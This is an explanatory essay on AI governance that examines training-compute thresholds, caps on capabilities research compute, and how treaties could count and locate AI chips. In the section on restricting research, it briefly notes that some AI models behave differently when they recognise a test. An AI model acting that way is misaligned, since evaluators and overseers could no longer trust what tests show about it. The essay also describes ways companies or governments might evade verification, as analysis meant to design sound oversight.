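Even if every developer stays below a limit, the models below it keep improving, partly because algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 3 each year, and adds that newer data suggest a much faster decline. The highest estimates are a factor of around 60 a year.

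If progress divides the required compute by g each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will need 10²⁶/gᵗ FLOP after t years. The table shows the result at both rates, along with the number of H100s that could complete the training run in 29 days.

| Time from now | FLOP needed at 3× a year | H100s | FLOP needed at 60× a year | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 10²⁶ | 100,000 |
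| 6 months | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 58,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 13,000 |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 33,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,700 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 2.8 × 10²² | 28 |

The compute needed to reach the capabilities that the limit is meant to restrict falls by nine-tenths in 2.1 years at the slower rate and in less than seven months at the faster rate. The last entry is hard to believe, because a rate that held for about a year may not continue, and this one implies that in two years a small company could match today's largest models with a few racks of chips.

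The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. The estimate of 3 is based on how well models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted text. Later training can greatly improve a model's score on coding or mathematics tests without making it much better at predicting text, so estimates from test scores come out higher. The fastest rates also describe catching up, meaning how much less compute a later developer needs to match a score that somebody has already reached. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because the later developer can use better data, published methods and the outputs of stronger models.

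There may be no single rate. Scher cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that several of the most important innovations help by different amounts in small and large runs. A gain measured at 10²⁶ FLOP might mostly disappear at 10²³ FLOP.

The rate of catching up is more relevant for a ceiling, because the worry is that someone below the limit will reach capabilities that used to require exceeding it. But that rate depends partly on having stronger models to learn from, and a worldwide ceiling would prevent new ones. The true rate of erosion would therefore probably be lower than 60, though nobody can say by how much.

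Distillation makes a model's own training compute misleading. Suppose a developer trains a model of 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens written by a much larger model. The formula gives 6 × 10²³ FLOP, far below every threshold above except the EU's test for general-purpose models, yet the small model has benefited from the 10²⁶ FLOP or more used to train the large one. The small model will rarely match the large one in everything. Lifland and colleagues see an advantage in limiting the leading US companies, since Chinese companies would then have weaker models to distill from.

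Reinforcement learning makes it harder to count the compute used in training and to predict from that count what the model can do. The usual formula counts 6 operations per parameter for each training token, which leaves out the work of generating the model's attempts at each task. The developer may train on only some of those attempts. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so if the model generates ten tokens for every one used in training, the total is 20 + 6 = 26 operations per parameter per training token, and the formula counts less than a quarter of it. An estimate based on the hardware would include all of it. But even an accurate count would leave the model's capabilities uncertain, because researchers understand the effect of reinforcement learning less well than the effect of the initial training run.

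A user can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer. A trillion-parameter model that writes a million tokens of reasoning uses about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, one fifty-millionth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. Even thousands of such attempts at a problem would use negligible compute compared with training, and a limit on training compute wouldn't count them.

More training compute doesn't always produce a better model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, a generally less capable model that OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenAI published neither figure. Epoch explained that OpenAI could improve a smaller model faster by putting more into reinforcement learning, and it expected training compute to grow again in later models. The case is therefore better evidence against ranking two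 models by FLOP than against a long-run link between compute and capability. It also shows that a company may train a smaller model for reasons other than avoiding a threshold.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Critics such as Hooker (2024), whom MIRI cites, argue against relying on compute thresholds because the link between compute and risk is loose and keeps changing, the rules for counting FLOP are unsettled, and a number that legislators choose today may catch harmless models while missing dangerous ones. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which put 98 statements to 166 experts in 2024, found them divided on the role of training compute thresholds, though they broadly agreed that different types of threshold should serve different purposes.

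The usual defense of compute thresholds is that they only have to identify which models deserve a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes regulators as using them to identify models of potential concern, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats them as a way to decide who must meet reporting and evaluation requirements. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" and allows for its errors. It doesn't count a model that can only transcribe speech as general-purpose, even if training took ten times its indicative figure of 10²³ FLOP. It can also apply the stricter duties to a model below 10²⁵ FLOP on other grounds.

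I find this reply convincing for the laws now on the books, where a wrongly included developer mostly loses some time on paperwork.

It works less well for a ceiling, which has no second stage. A limit that is too low prevents developers from training useful models, and one that is too high may let someone train a dangerous model without breaking the rule.

MIRI defends a ceiling on training compute because a developer can estimate the FLOP before training starts. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, so it argues for a low limit. Its draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Some models near the 2025 frontier used more than that, and a run of that size costs around a million dollars. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need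 approval and monitoring. Further training of an existing model would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP.

MIRI calls even this a gamble. It expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into force. If training became 3 times as efficient each year, after two years 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what would have required 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. At 60 times a year, it would achieve what would have required 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, several times more than the largest training runs of 2025 used.

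### Lowering the limit over time

The simplest way to counter erosion is to lower the limit as algorithms improve. If the limit starts at T₀ and falls by a factor of g each year, it is T₀/gᵗ after t years. But regulators have to choose g, and the limit will let capability rise if g is too low or prohibit ordinary work if g is too high. At the two rates above, a limit that began at 10²⁶ would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ or 2.8 × 10²² after two years.

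A lower limit is also harder to enforce because, as MIRI points out, a run on 1,000 chips is far less noticeable than one on 100,000. MIRI chose to start monitoring at 10²² partly because hobbyists wouldn't reach it by accident. A limit that fell from 10²⁶ would reach 10²² in a little over eight years at the slower rate and in 27 months at the faster one.

Existing laws are likely to raise their thresholds instead. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it covers models at the frontier, which means a higher threshold as the frontier advances. The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The EU's law requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary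 legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the 10²⁵ threshold and that the Commission had not committed to an update. A threshold that has to rise to keep picking out the leading models can't also serve for long as a ceiling on capability, which has to fall.

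### Capping research compute

Lifland objects to limiting only training runs because researchers can keep improving the software in the meantime. He calls the accumulated, unused improvements a "software overhang". Suppose a limit holds for two years while algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year. The first developer allowed a larger run can apply all of that progress at once and get nine times as much from every FLOP. Capability then jumps, even though the limit was meant to give people time to adjust. While the limit holds, someone outside the agreement may also steal the unused methods or otherwise learn of them.

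Lifland therefore prefers to cap the compute for AI R&D as a whole, which would slow the experiments that produce the improvements. The cap would also cover AI systems that do research, since they run on the same chips. Verifying it would require the audited disclosures he proposes, whereas a limit on large runs might take less to verify.

How well the cap works depends on how much software progress relies on compute, and Scher notes that no public evidence settles this. If cutting research compute to a quarter halved the speed of progress, two years of software progress would bring a factor of 3 instead of 9. The cap would slow progress less if researchers can make up for missing chips by choosing experiments more carefully. Lifland and colleagues suggest another way to slow the research, which is to let companies use a model for automated R&D only if it finished training at least some months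 earlier, perhaps nine.

### Restricting the research itself

Some research needs so little compute that no cap would stop it. Scher, who works at MIRI, cites a study by Barnett (2025) of the innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers made about half of these innovations with less than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total, which eight H100s can perform in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

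The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), therefore pairs its compute limits with restrictions on research, and Scher examines how governments could verify them. There are some reasons to think these restrictions could work. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a hidden group with a few chips could produce ideas but would struggle to learn which ones matter. The number of people able to advance the frontier is also small, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands. Scher expects that making the research a crime would reduce total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls this figure speculative.

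He lists 28 possible measures. In known AI companies, an AI system could read all the code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations, so that human inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets. Someone would have to make sure the company submitted everything and its staff couldn't fool the reviewing system. Inspectors could also work inside the company full time, as US regulators have done at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

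Before a large training run at a monitored data centre, the developer submits its code, and reviewers look for methods that didn't exist when the restrictions began. A secret group might still discover a better algorithm, but couldn't use it on the largest clusters without revealing it. Inspectors could also test new models. If compute is fixed and research has stopped, a model much better than its predecessors suggests that someone broke a rule. But some models now behave differently when they recognise a test, and Scher would treat a surprising score only as a reason to investigate.

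Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of detecting secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar scheme for AI. International inspectors could also search suspected sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand such inspections, but none has used it.

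Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and automating AI research makes it worse. As long as research needs rare experts, investigators can look for them. Once AI systems can do the research, a hidden group needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Investigators therefore still need to find the chips, even if research is restricted.

They also create risks that a FLOP limit mostly avoids. Scher acknowledges that a government with the power to read researchers' files and monitor their devices could use it against political opponents or legitimate science. He also does not define which research to prohibit, and code reviewers and inspectors could not begin work without that definition.

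## Deciding which work counts against the limit

A limit on research compute requires someone to decide which research counts. In November 2026 Dean and Larsen suggested capping capabilities R&D at 15 per cent of a company's compute. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. They aren't very confident in any one detail of the plan. Under a cap like this, a company can make room for more capabilities work by moving existing jobs out of that category. A minimum for safety research similarly tempts companies to relabel other work as safety research.

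The cap needs a definition of capabilities work, and the floor needs a separate definition of safety research, because much of what an AI company does, such as answering customers' questions, is neither.

### Broad and narrow definitions

Westover and Sheffield want a definition of "capabilities activities" that meets three requirements. Cutting the compute spent on these activities must substantially slow AI progress. This must stay true when companies change or redescribe their work to escape the category. And reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps. For example, two experts might agree that a job generates training data but disagree about whether the data is any good.

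The simplest rule that meets all three requirements is to count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, which leaves the company nothing to relabel. But the rule doesn't fit a limit set as a share of compute. All the compute in use would count as capabilities work, so a 15 per cent cap would leave 85 per cent of the chips idle. The limit would have to be a number of GPU-hours, and it would restrict serving customers as much as research. Westover and Sheffield give two reasons to accept a more complicated definition: companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety, and outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do.

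Westover and Sheffield therefore leave some work out of the capabilities total, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If auditors found either exclusion too hard to apply, dropping it would simplify the definition. In doubtful cases they prefer to count too much as capabilities work, but they think the classification matters little for work that uses very little compute. That is sensible for a rule that limits compute. Under any definition, a cap would barely affect the innovations in Barnett's study that needed only a few chips.

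Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when the work also helps safety. The main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. Read literally, the rule covers nearly everything a research team does, because even fixing a bug in a shared tool helps everyone who uses it.

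Their reporting categories are looser. R&D counts as non-capabilities work if its effect on capabilities is "minimal", and internal inference counts as safety work if it has no "significant" effect. A project that speeds up training by 0.1 per cent has a positive effect, but arguably a minimal one, so an auditor would need to know which wording applies. Dean and Larsen don't think the exact definition matters much as long as companies can't get large capability gains from the compute it leaves out. Westover and Sheffield's second requirement is much the same. (Larsen commented on a draft of their definition, so the similarity isn't independent confirmation.)

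A much narrower definition would count only the initial training of large models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains why this no longer works. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, initial training used 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, but developers now also rely heavily on distillation, AI-written training data, and later training that teaches models to reason. These methods can use a lot of compute, and a company could expand them freely under a cap that left them out.

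### Six hard cases

If everything a company does counts, all six cases below are capabilities work. The table applies the other two definitions. Dean and Larsen explicitly classify misuse classifiers and customer conversations that feed into training. The other entries follow from each proposal's principles, and a company could contest some of them.

| Work | Dean and Larsen: any positive effect counts | Westover and Sheffield: some narrow work is left out |
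|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research that also improves training | Capabilities | Probably capabilities, because the benefit is no longer narrow |
| Safety evaluations reused as training tasks | Capabilities once reused | Probably capabilities once reused |
| Internal coding agents | Capabilities if they support capabilities R&D | Probably capabilities unless they serve an excluded project |
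| Customer conversations later trained on | Capabilities | Probably capabilities |
| Product fine-tuning | Capabilities if it makes the model more capable | Left out if narrow |
| Misuse classifiers | Separate category, outside capabilities | Probably left out as narrow safety work |

Suppose interpretability researchers, who study a model's internals, discover in January that some kinds of training document teach it nothing, and in June the company stops training on them. The company honestly logged the January work as safety research. If later effects don't count, a company can keep such work from counting against the limit by waiting until the quarter closes to use a finding. If the auditor reopens old entries, the company never knows how much of its allowance is left. One compromise is to charge the hours spent on the research to the quarter in which the training team adopts the finding.

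The auditor would need the project's code and datasets, both of which Dean and Larsen want companies to log. Their log would also link each research job to the jobs and AI agents it started. But a finding can pass between teams in conversation, without leaving a link between jobs. The auditor would therefore have to interview researchers and read the training team's reasons for changing its methods.

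**Safety evaluations.** An evaluation consists of tasks and a way to score the answers, which reinforcement learning also needs. If a company trains a model on a test of whether it can break into a computer, the model practices breaking in. The number of attempts can help distinguish testing from training. A test with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each produces 5,000 transcripts. If the log shows five million attempts at the same tasks, the company is probably collecting training data. Dean and Larsen's log records whether internal inference feeds into training, and an auditor could check the entry by searching the training data for the test's tasks and transcripts.

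**Internal coding agents.** An agent does capabilities work when it writes training code, but not when it writes payroll software. Many agents will work on tools that both safety and capabilities teams use. Dividing an agent's hours according to the jobs that use its code would let a company lower the capabilities share by launching thousands of trivial safety jobs. Counting work on shared tools as capabilities work avoids this. The auditor would need the agent's transcripts, the account that started it and a list of the research jobs it launched.

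Lifland and colleagues propose letting only older models help with AI R&D, which raises the same problem because an auditor must decide when a model is helping. They think this is feasible with some trial and error. They would prefer to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if these made the rule too complex or too easy to exploit.

Dean and Larsen count the compute used for a customer conversation as capabilities compute if the company trains on the conversation or a paraphrase of it. In their example of a company that isn't pacing, the 66 per cent for capabilities appears to be 64 per cent for R&D plus 2 per cent for such conversations. But a company can store conversations now and train on them after the cap ends, so a classification that is correct today may later become wrong.

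Lifland and colleagues would prohibit training on customer data. They would also stop companies from buying AI-generated data, because a customer could use a model to produce training data and send it back to the developer. An auditor would need to see the source of each training dataset, the company's data contracts, and its logs. Some customers' conversations are not stored, so Dean and Larsen's log would contain the number of tokens but no transcript, and the auditor could not see what those customers were doing.

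The two definitions differ most on **product fine-tuning**. Both probably exclude training a model further to write in a bank's house style, because this is narrow product development that makes the model little or no more capable. But training a model to write better code improves a product and also creates a better tool for AI research. An exclusion for product work would have to leave out coding products, or companies could use it to avoid counting a great deal of capabilities R&D.

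To judge such a job, an auditor would need the training data and the model's scores on general tests before and after tuning, since tests of only the product's own tasks could miss wider gains. The auditor would also need to know whether any later model used the tuned model's weights, data or outputs.

**Misuse classifiers** are models that check for misuse, such as requests for help with a weapon. Dean and Larsen give them their own category, which rises from 4 to 11 per cent of compute in their example when the company paces. But a company can also use the same classifier to filter training data, which Dean and Larsen count as capabilities work, or use its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. So the auditor needs to see what the classifier reads and where its scores go. Their log includes the first, because each monitoring job must point to the work it monitors.

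Running classifiers shouldn't count toward a floor for safety *research* either. If it did, a company could meet more of the floor each year simply by serving more customers.

### What each error costs

A definition that is too broad penalises safety research, while one that is too narrow lets companies rename capabilities work. A simple model helps to compare the two. Let C be the share of compute used for ordinary capabilities R&D and M the share used for mixed work, meaning safety research that also helps capabilities. Let s be how much an hour of mixed work helps capabilities, relative to an hour of ordinary capabilities R&D. The effective share going to capabilities is then

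E = C + s × M.

Nobody has measured s. In their modelling, Lifland and colleagues assume that using 25 per cent of compute for safety research advances capabilities as much as using an extra 5 per cent for capabilities R&D, so s = 0.2. The table uses this value for honest mixed work. It also assumes that the cap is 15 per cent and that safety researchers want 10 per cent for mixed projects.

| Definition | What the company does | C | M | E |
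|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: mixed work counts against the cap | Funds the mixed projects | 5% | 10% | 7% |
| Broad | Cancels them | 15% | 0% | 15% |
| Narrow: mixed work doesn't count | Does honest mixed work | 15% | 10% | 17% |
| Narrow | Renames capabilities work as mixed (s = 1) | 15% | 10% | 25% |

Under the narrow definition, an honest company exceeds the cap by only two percentage points and keeps its safety research, but a dishonest one can exceed the cap on effective capabilities compute by two-thirds. The broad definition always keeps that compute within the cap, but a company under competitive pressure will probably cancel the mixed projects first. The broad definition is the better choice for a cap that companies have strong reasons to evade. A company that wants to publish its own figures, with no limit attached, could reasonably use a narrower one.

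Counting each hour of mixed work as a fifth of an hour works only if auditors can already detect capabilities work that has been renamed as mixed work. Under a 15 per cent cap, a company that did no ordinary capabilities R&D could use 75 per cent of its compute for mixed work, since 75 × 0.2 = 15. If all of that were renamed capabilities work, the company would be doing five times what the cap allows.

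A company with both a cap and a floor has even less reason to fund mixed projects if they count toward the cap but not the floor. Regulators could count mixed work toward both. Under a 15 per cent cap and a 25 per cent floor, at least 10 per cent of compute would still have to go to safety research with no benefit for capabilities. The cap would be as strict as before, but the company could meet up to 15 percentage points of the floor with work it would have done anyway.

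### Rules that need a less exact line

Lifland and colleagues doubt that regulators can separate safety research from capabilities research, because companies know more about the work than regulators do and most research is probably a mixture of both. Their floor therefore requires companies to publish the safety work. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay for all of it and share the results with its competitors. An auditor mainly has to check that the company published everything, which is easier than judging what each project was for.

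Requiring publication can make safety research less useful, because companies won't want to experiment on their best code and methods if they must then reveal them. Tan conjectures in *Writing* that AI companies already have a store of alignment research they can't publish because it is too closely related to their secrets about later-stage training. If he is right, a publication rule would exclude some of the research most relevant to current models.

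Lifland and colleagues would start with a floor of about 5 per cent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would publish all results and most code, with exceptions agreed beforehand for details such as a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more, but would still have to publish any progress on capabilities. If the scheme produced safety research without too much capabilities progress, the floor could rise to 25 per cent. Publication removes most of a company's private gain from mislabelling capabilities work as safety research, but the published methods can still help other developers, including those outside the cap.

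The Institute for Progress would restrict much less work, moving resources out of only the riskiest research once a developer crosses a threshold. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want any intervention to target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. They also want it to have few downsides if the feared risks never appear, and to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, disadvantaging cautious companies and countries, or creating a regulator that others could easily misuse.

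This approach would probably not restrict interpretability work that makes training slightly cheaper, or most product fine-tuning. Its main target would be coding agents that carry out AI research with little human involvement. It would spare much of the research that a broad cap penalises, but it requires separating the riskiest capabilities research from the rest, which could be as hard as separating capabilities research from safety research. A more efficient training method developed in a permitted project can also still improve the agents that do the restricted research.

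Regulators could ease this problem by checking what a model can do before checking what each job is for. Fist and colleagues describe a US bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require reports on internal models able to "materially accelerate or automate" AI research without being prompted. A test like this could identify the models whose use needs close auditing, but not which uses to restrict.

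Fist and Khan disagree with Westover and Sheffield partly because their aims differ. Westover and Sheffield need a definition under which cutting compute slows AI progress as a whole. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan emphasise the benefits that slower progress could forfeit, such as new cures for diseases, and think that good preparation might let capabilities advance faster than they do today while keeping the risks manageable. A rule limited to the riskiest research leaves out too much for someone who thinks general progress is itself the danger.

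OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that would avoid classifying work. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Pachocki suggested in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, the loss over n tokens is

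L = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ.

A model's loss is lower when it predicts text better. For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.1. An auditor would measure the loss on an agreed set of texts and wouldn't have to decide whether any project was safety research.

A limit on a model's loss is an output commitment, which restricts the model but lets the research continue. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Reinforcement learning comes later and doesn't affect the loss, so a company could keep its loss at the limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its models better at AI research. To restrict that work, companies would also need to limit capabilities after reinforcement learning or cap the compute they use for it.

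## Finding and counting the chips

A cap on research compute restricts only the chips that the verifier knows about. Suppose a company lists 100,000 chips, keeps capabilities R&D at 15 per cent of them, and also runs 20,000 unlisted chips on capabilities R&D full time. Capabilities R&D then takes up the equivalent of 35,000 of the company's 120,000 chips, or 29 per cent, but auditors who check the listed chips will find nothing wrong.

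A verifier can search for the buildings that hold chips or follow the chips from the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes doing both but relying mainly on following the chips. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at making several small ones work as one. Chips come from a handful of companies, and the number of chips a developer has is a better measure of what it can do than the number of its buildings.

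### Counting from the factory

The basic method is subtraction:

missing chips = chips produced − chips registered − chips destroyed.

Makers report how many chips they have made, owners report how many they hold, and inspectors who watch the destruction report how many have been destroyed. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, counts a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Otherwise an owner could report working chips as broken.

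Even a small percentage error in the records matters when the total is large. If factories had made 10 million H100-equivalents and the records were wrong by 1 per cent, the verifier could not account for 100,000 chips, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 29 days.

To find chips already sold, the authorities would collect several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. MIRI expects this to help even against secret government projects, since most of them probably bought from a supplier that kept records. But a sales record shows only a chip's first buyer, so the authorities can't use it to trace the chip further if that buyer was a shell company that has since closed.

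New chips are easier to count. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would monitor the plants that make AI processors and their high-bandwidth memory (fast memory packed next to the processor), then follow the chips through testing, assembly, sale and installation. A plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Most AI chips come from one family of TSMC processes that probably only two or three plants can run, and two or three companies make most of the memory. But China has its own growing supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese plants too.

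A verifier may need to count old AI chips as well as new ones, even though the new ones will soon outnumber them and AI chips typically last only a few years. MIRI argues that the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the total. I think that is right for a ceiling on training runs, because having 50 million chips on the list doesn't help if another 100,000 are missing.

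### Which clusters MIRI would register

MIRI's proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP. To enforce these limits, it would require every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in one place, are in machines connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the requirement would affect few private individuals.

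The figure of 16 comes from how long a forbidden run would take. Sixteen H100s have a combined peak of 16 × 990 = 15,840 trillion FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation they sustain about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so

10²⁴ ÷ (6.3 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

MIRI itself estimates two years, because it assumes faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation. On either estimate, someone who stayed just below the registration threshold would take a long time to reach the limit.

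The line does much less to enforce the treaty's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models. Sixteen H100s could reach that limit in six months, or in 73 days on MIRI's assumptions. Better algorithms also weaken the line. If training became 3 times as efficient each year, after two years a pair of H100s could do what 16 did at the start. MIRI warns that if this continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and it doubts that anyone could or should monitor them. This is one reason it also wants to restrict research.

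Other proposals set the threshold much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements, lists two that would start licensing or monitoring clusters at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s. A verifier would find clusters of this size more easily than smaller ones, but 1,000 unregistered H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. The higher thresholds make sense only if the limits on training are also higher, and both proposals prohibit training only above 10²⁷ FLOP.

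Governments would submit the register MIRI proposes within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. It would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, but might have to move a small cluster into a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

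### What each method can find

MIRI rates the methods for finding chips for different cluster sizes. The table gives its ratings for one country checking on another, and the time each cluster would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP under MIRI's assumptions.

| | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.1 | 1.2 | 12 | 117 | 731 |
| MIRI's target for registering them | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 100 | Year 2 |
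| Mandatory reporting | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Production and sales records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Site inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Some use |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Very useful | Some use | – | – |
| Electricity monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | – | – | – |
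| Location tracking through chip software | – | – | – | Some use | Some use |
| Interviews | Some use | Some use | Some use | Some use | Some use |
| Black-market monitoring | – | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

Except for the very largest clusters, the target dates fall at about the time a hidden cluster could finish a forbidden run. They also conflict with the treaty's text, which gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the threshold, while the appendix that contains the ratings gives an expected time of two years for the smallest of these clusters.

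The ratings are MIRI's judgments, and the one for mandatory reporting seems generous, because only people who obey the rule will report their chips. The rule helps against cheats mainly by making possession of an undeclared cluster a violation in itself.

**Power and satellite evidence** works well for large sites and hardly at all for small ones. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling. Supplying that much power requires substations and transmission lines that even commercial satellites can photograph, and the waste heat shows up in thermal images. A thousand H100s draw 0.7 megawatts, and 16 draw about 11 kilowatts, no more than a home charger for an electric car. Images of power lines also don't show what the power is for. An aluminium smelter uses as much electricity as a large data centre, so MIRI suggests inspectors might visit every smelter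 to make sure nobody has converted one.

**Site visits** can resolve what the images leave uncertain. A data centre is unmistakable from inside, and inspectors can count the chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. But inspectors need to know where to go. The treaty would allow up to 20 challenge inspections, or short-notice visits to suspected sites, in each country per year. The host government would have 24 hours to grant access. During that time, officials from another member could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

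A challenge inspection would also need the agreement of the treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus. Under the current draft, either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would continue to gather their own intelligence, but the inspectors would still have no access to the site.

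**Reports from staff** can reveal clusters of any size. A hidden data centre needs technicians, cooling engineers, suppliers and researchers, and any of them may report it. MIRI would prohibit retaliation, offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and void any contract that stops people from reporting violations. OpenAI's agreements with departing staff show why that last provision matters. However, verifiers can't control whether or when someone comes forward. If no one does, there may be nothing to report, or the people who know may be loyal or afraid.

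Below about 1,000 chips, the verifier depends mostly on paper trails and people. MIRI says that clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but it is unsure about clusters of 1,000 and says that those below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

### Location checks on the chips themselves

Chips that could prove their location would save inspectors many trips. The usual proposal estimates a chip's location from its response time. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a trusted server in a known place sends a signal to the chip, which answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Engineers have already demonstrated this method on H100s.

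No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's answer arrives t milliseconds after a server sends its request, the chip is at most 150 × t kilometres from the server, because the signal has to go there and back. For example, if a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer after 6 milliseconds, the chip must be within 900 kilometres. Mainland China is about 2,000 kilometres away, so an answer from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

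The check can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, because the owner can delay an answer but can't speed it up. A poor connection can also slow the answer, so a chip in Malaysia might take 20 milliseconds. Chips that are switched off, disconnected or still in their boxes don't answer at all, so the verifier would have to treat a long silence as a reason for a visit.

The main weakness is the chip's private key, the secret number it uses to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location, for example by having another device answer from the permitted country. They think chips probably need better tamper protection before anyone can rely on such checks against a government. Chips already in use would need a software update, which their owners could refuse. MIRI therefore considers location tracking a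 supplement that would mainly catch private groups. Physical inspection requires the host's permission but no new technology.

### Training spread over many small sites

If only clusters above a certain size must be registered, a developer could avoid registration through decentralised training, which would divide the chips among many smaller sites. MIRI's treaty prohibits this, but the prohibition does little if violations go undetected. Even if inspectors found one of the sites, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

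MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reviews published experiments and introduces a simulator that estimates how efficiently a network of small sites could train a model. The ordinary internet is far slower than the connections inside a data centre, so the sites lose time or do less useful work. The simulator extrapolates from the efficiency losses measured in smaller experiments to networks larger than anyone has tried.

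The results exposed a gap in the treaty's definition of a cluster, which was based only on computing speed. Memory limits how large a model a site can work on, and some chips have more memory for their speed than others. A site could therefore stay under the speed limit while having more memory than 16 H100s. The new definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. MIRI estimates that this change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites.

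The higher cost alone wouldn't stop a government that badly wanted the model. The number of sites probably matters more, because each one needs a building, power, equipment and visits from technicians. Suppose each site has a one in a thousand chance of being discovered each year, independently of the others. With 2,000 sites, the chance that all of them stay hidden for a year is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about one in seven. With 10,000 sites, it is about one in 22,000.

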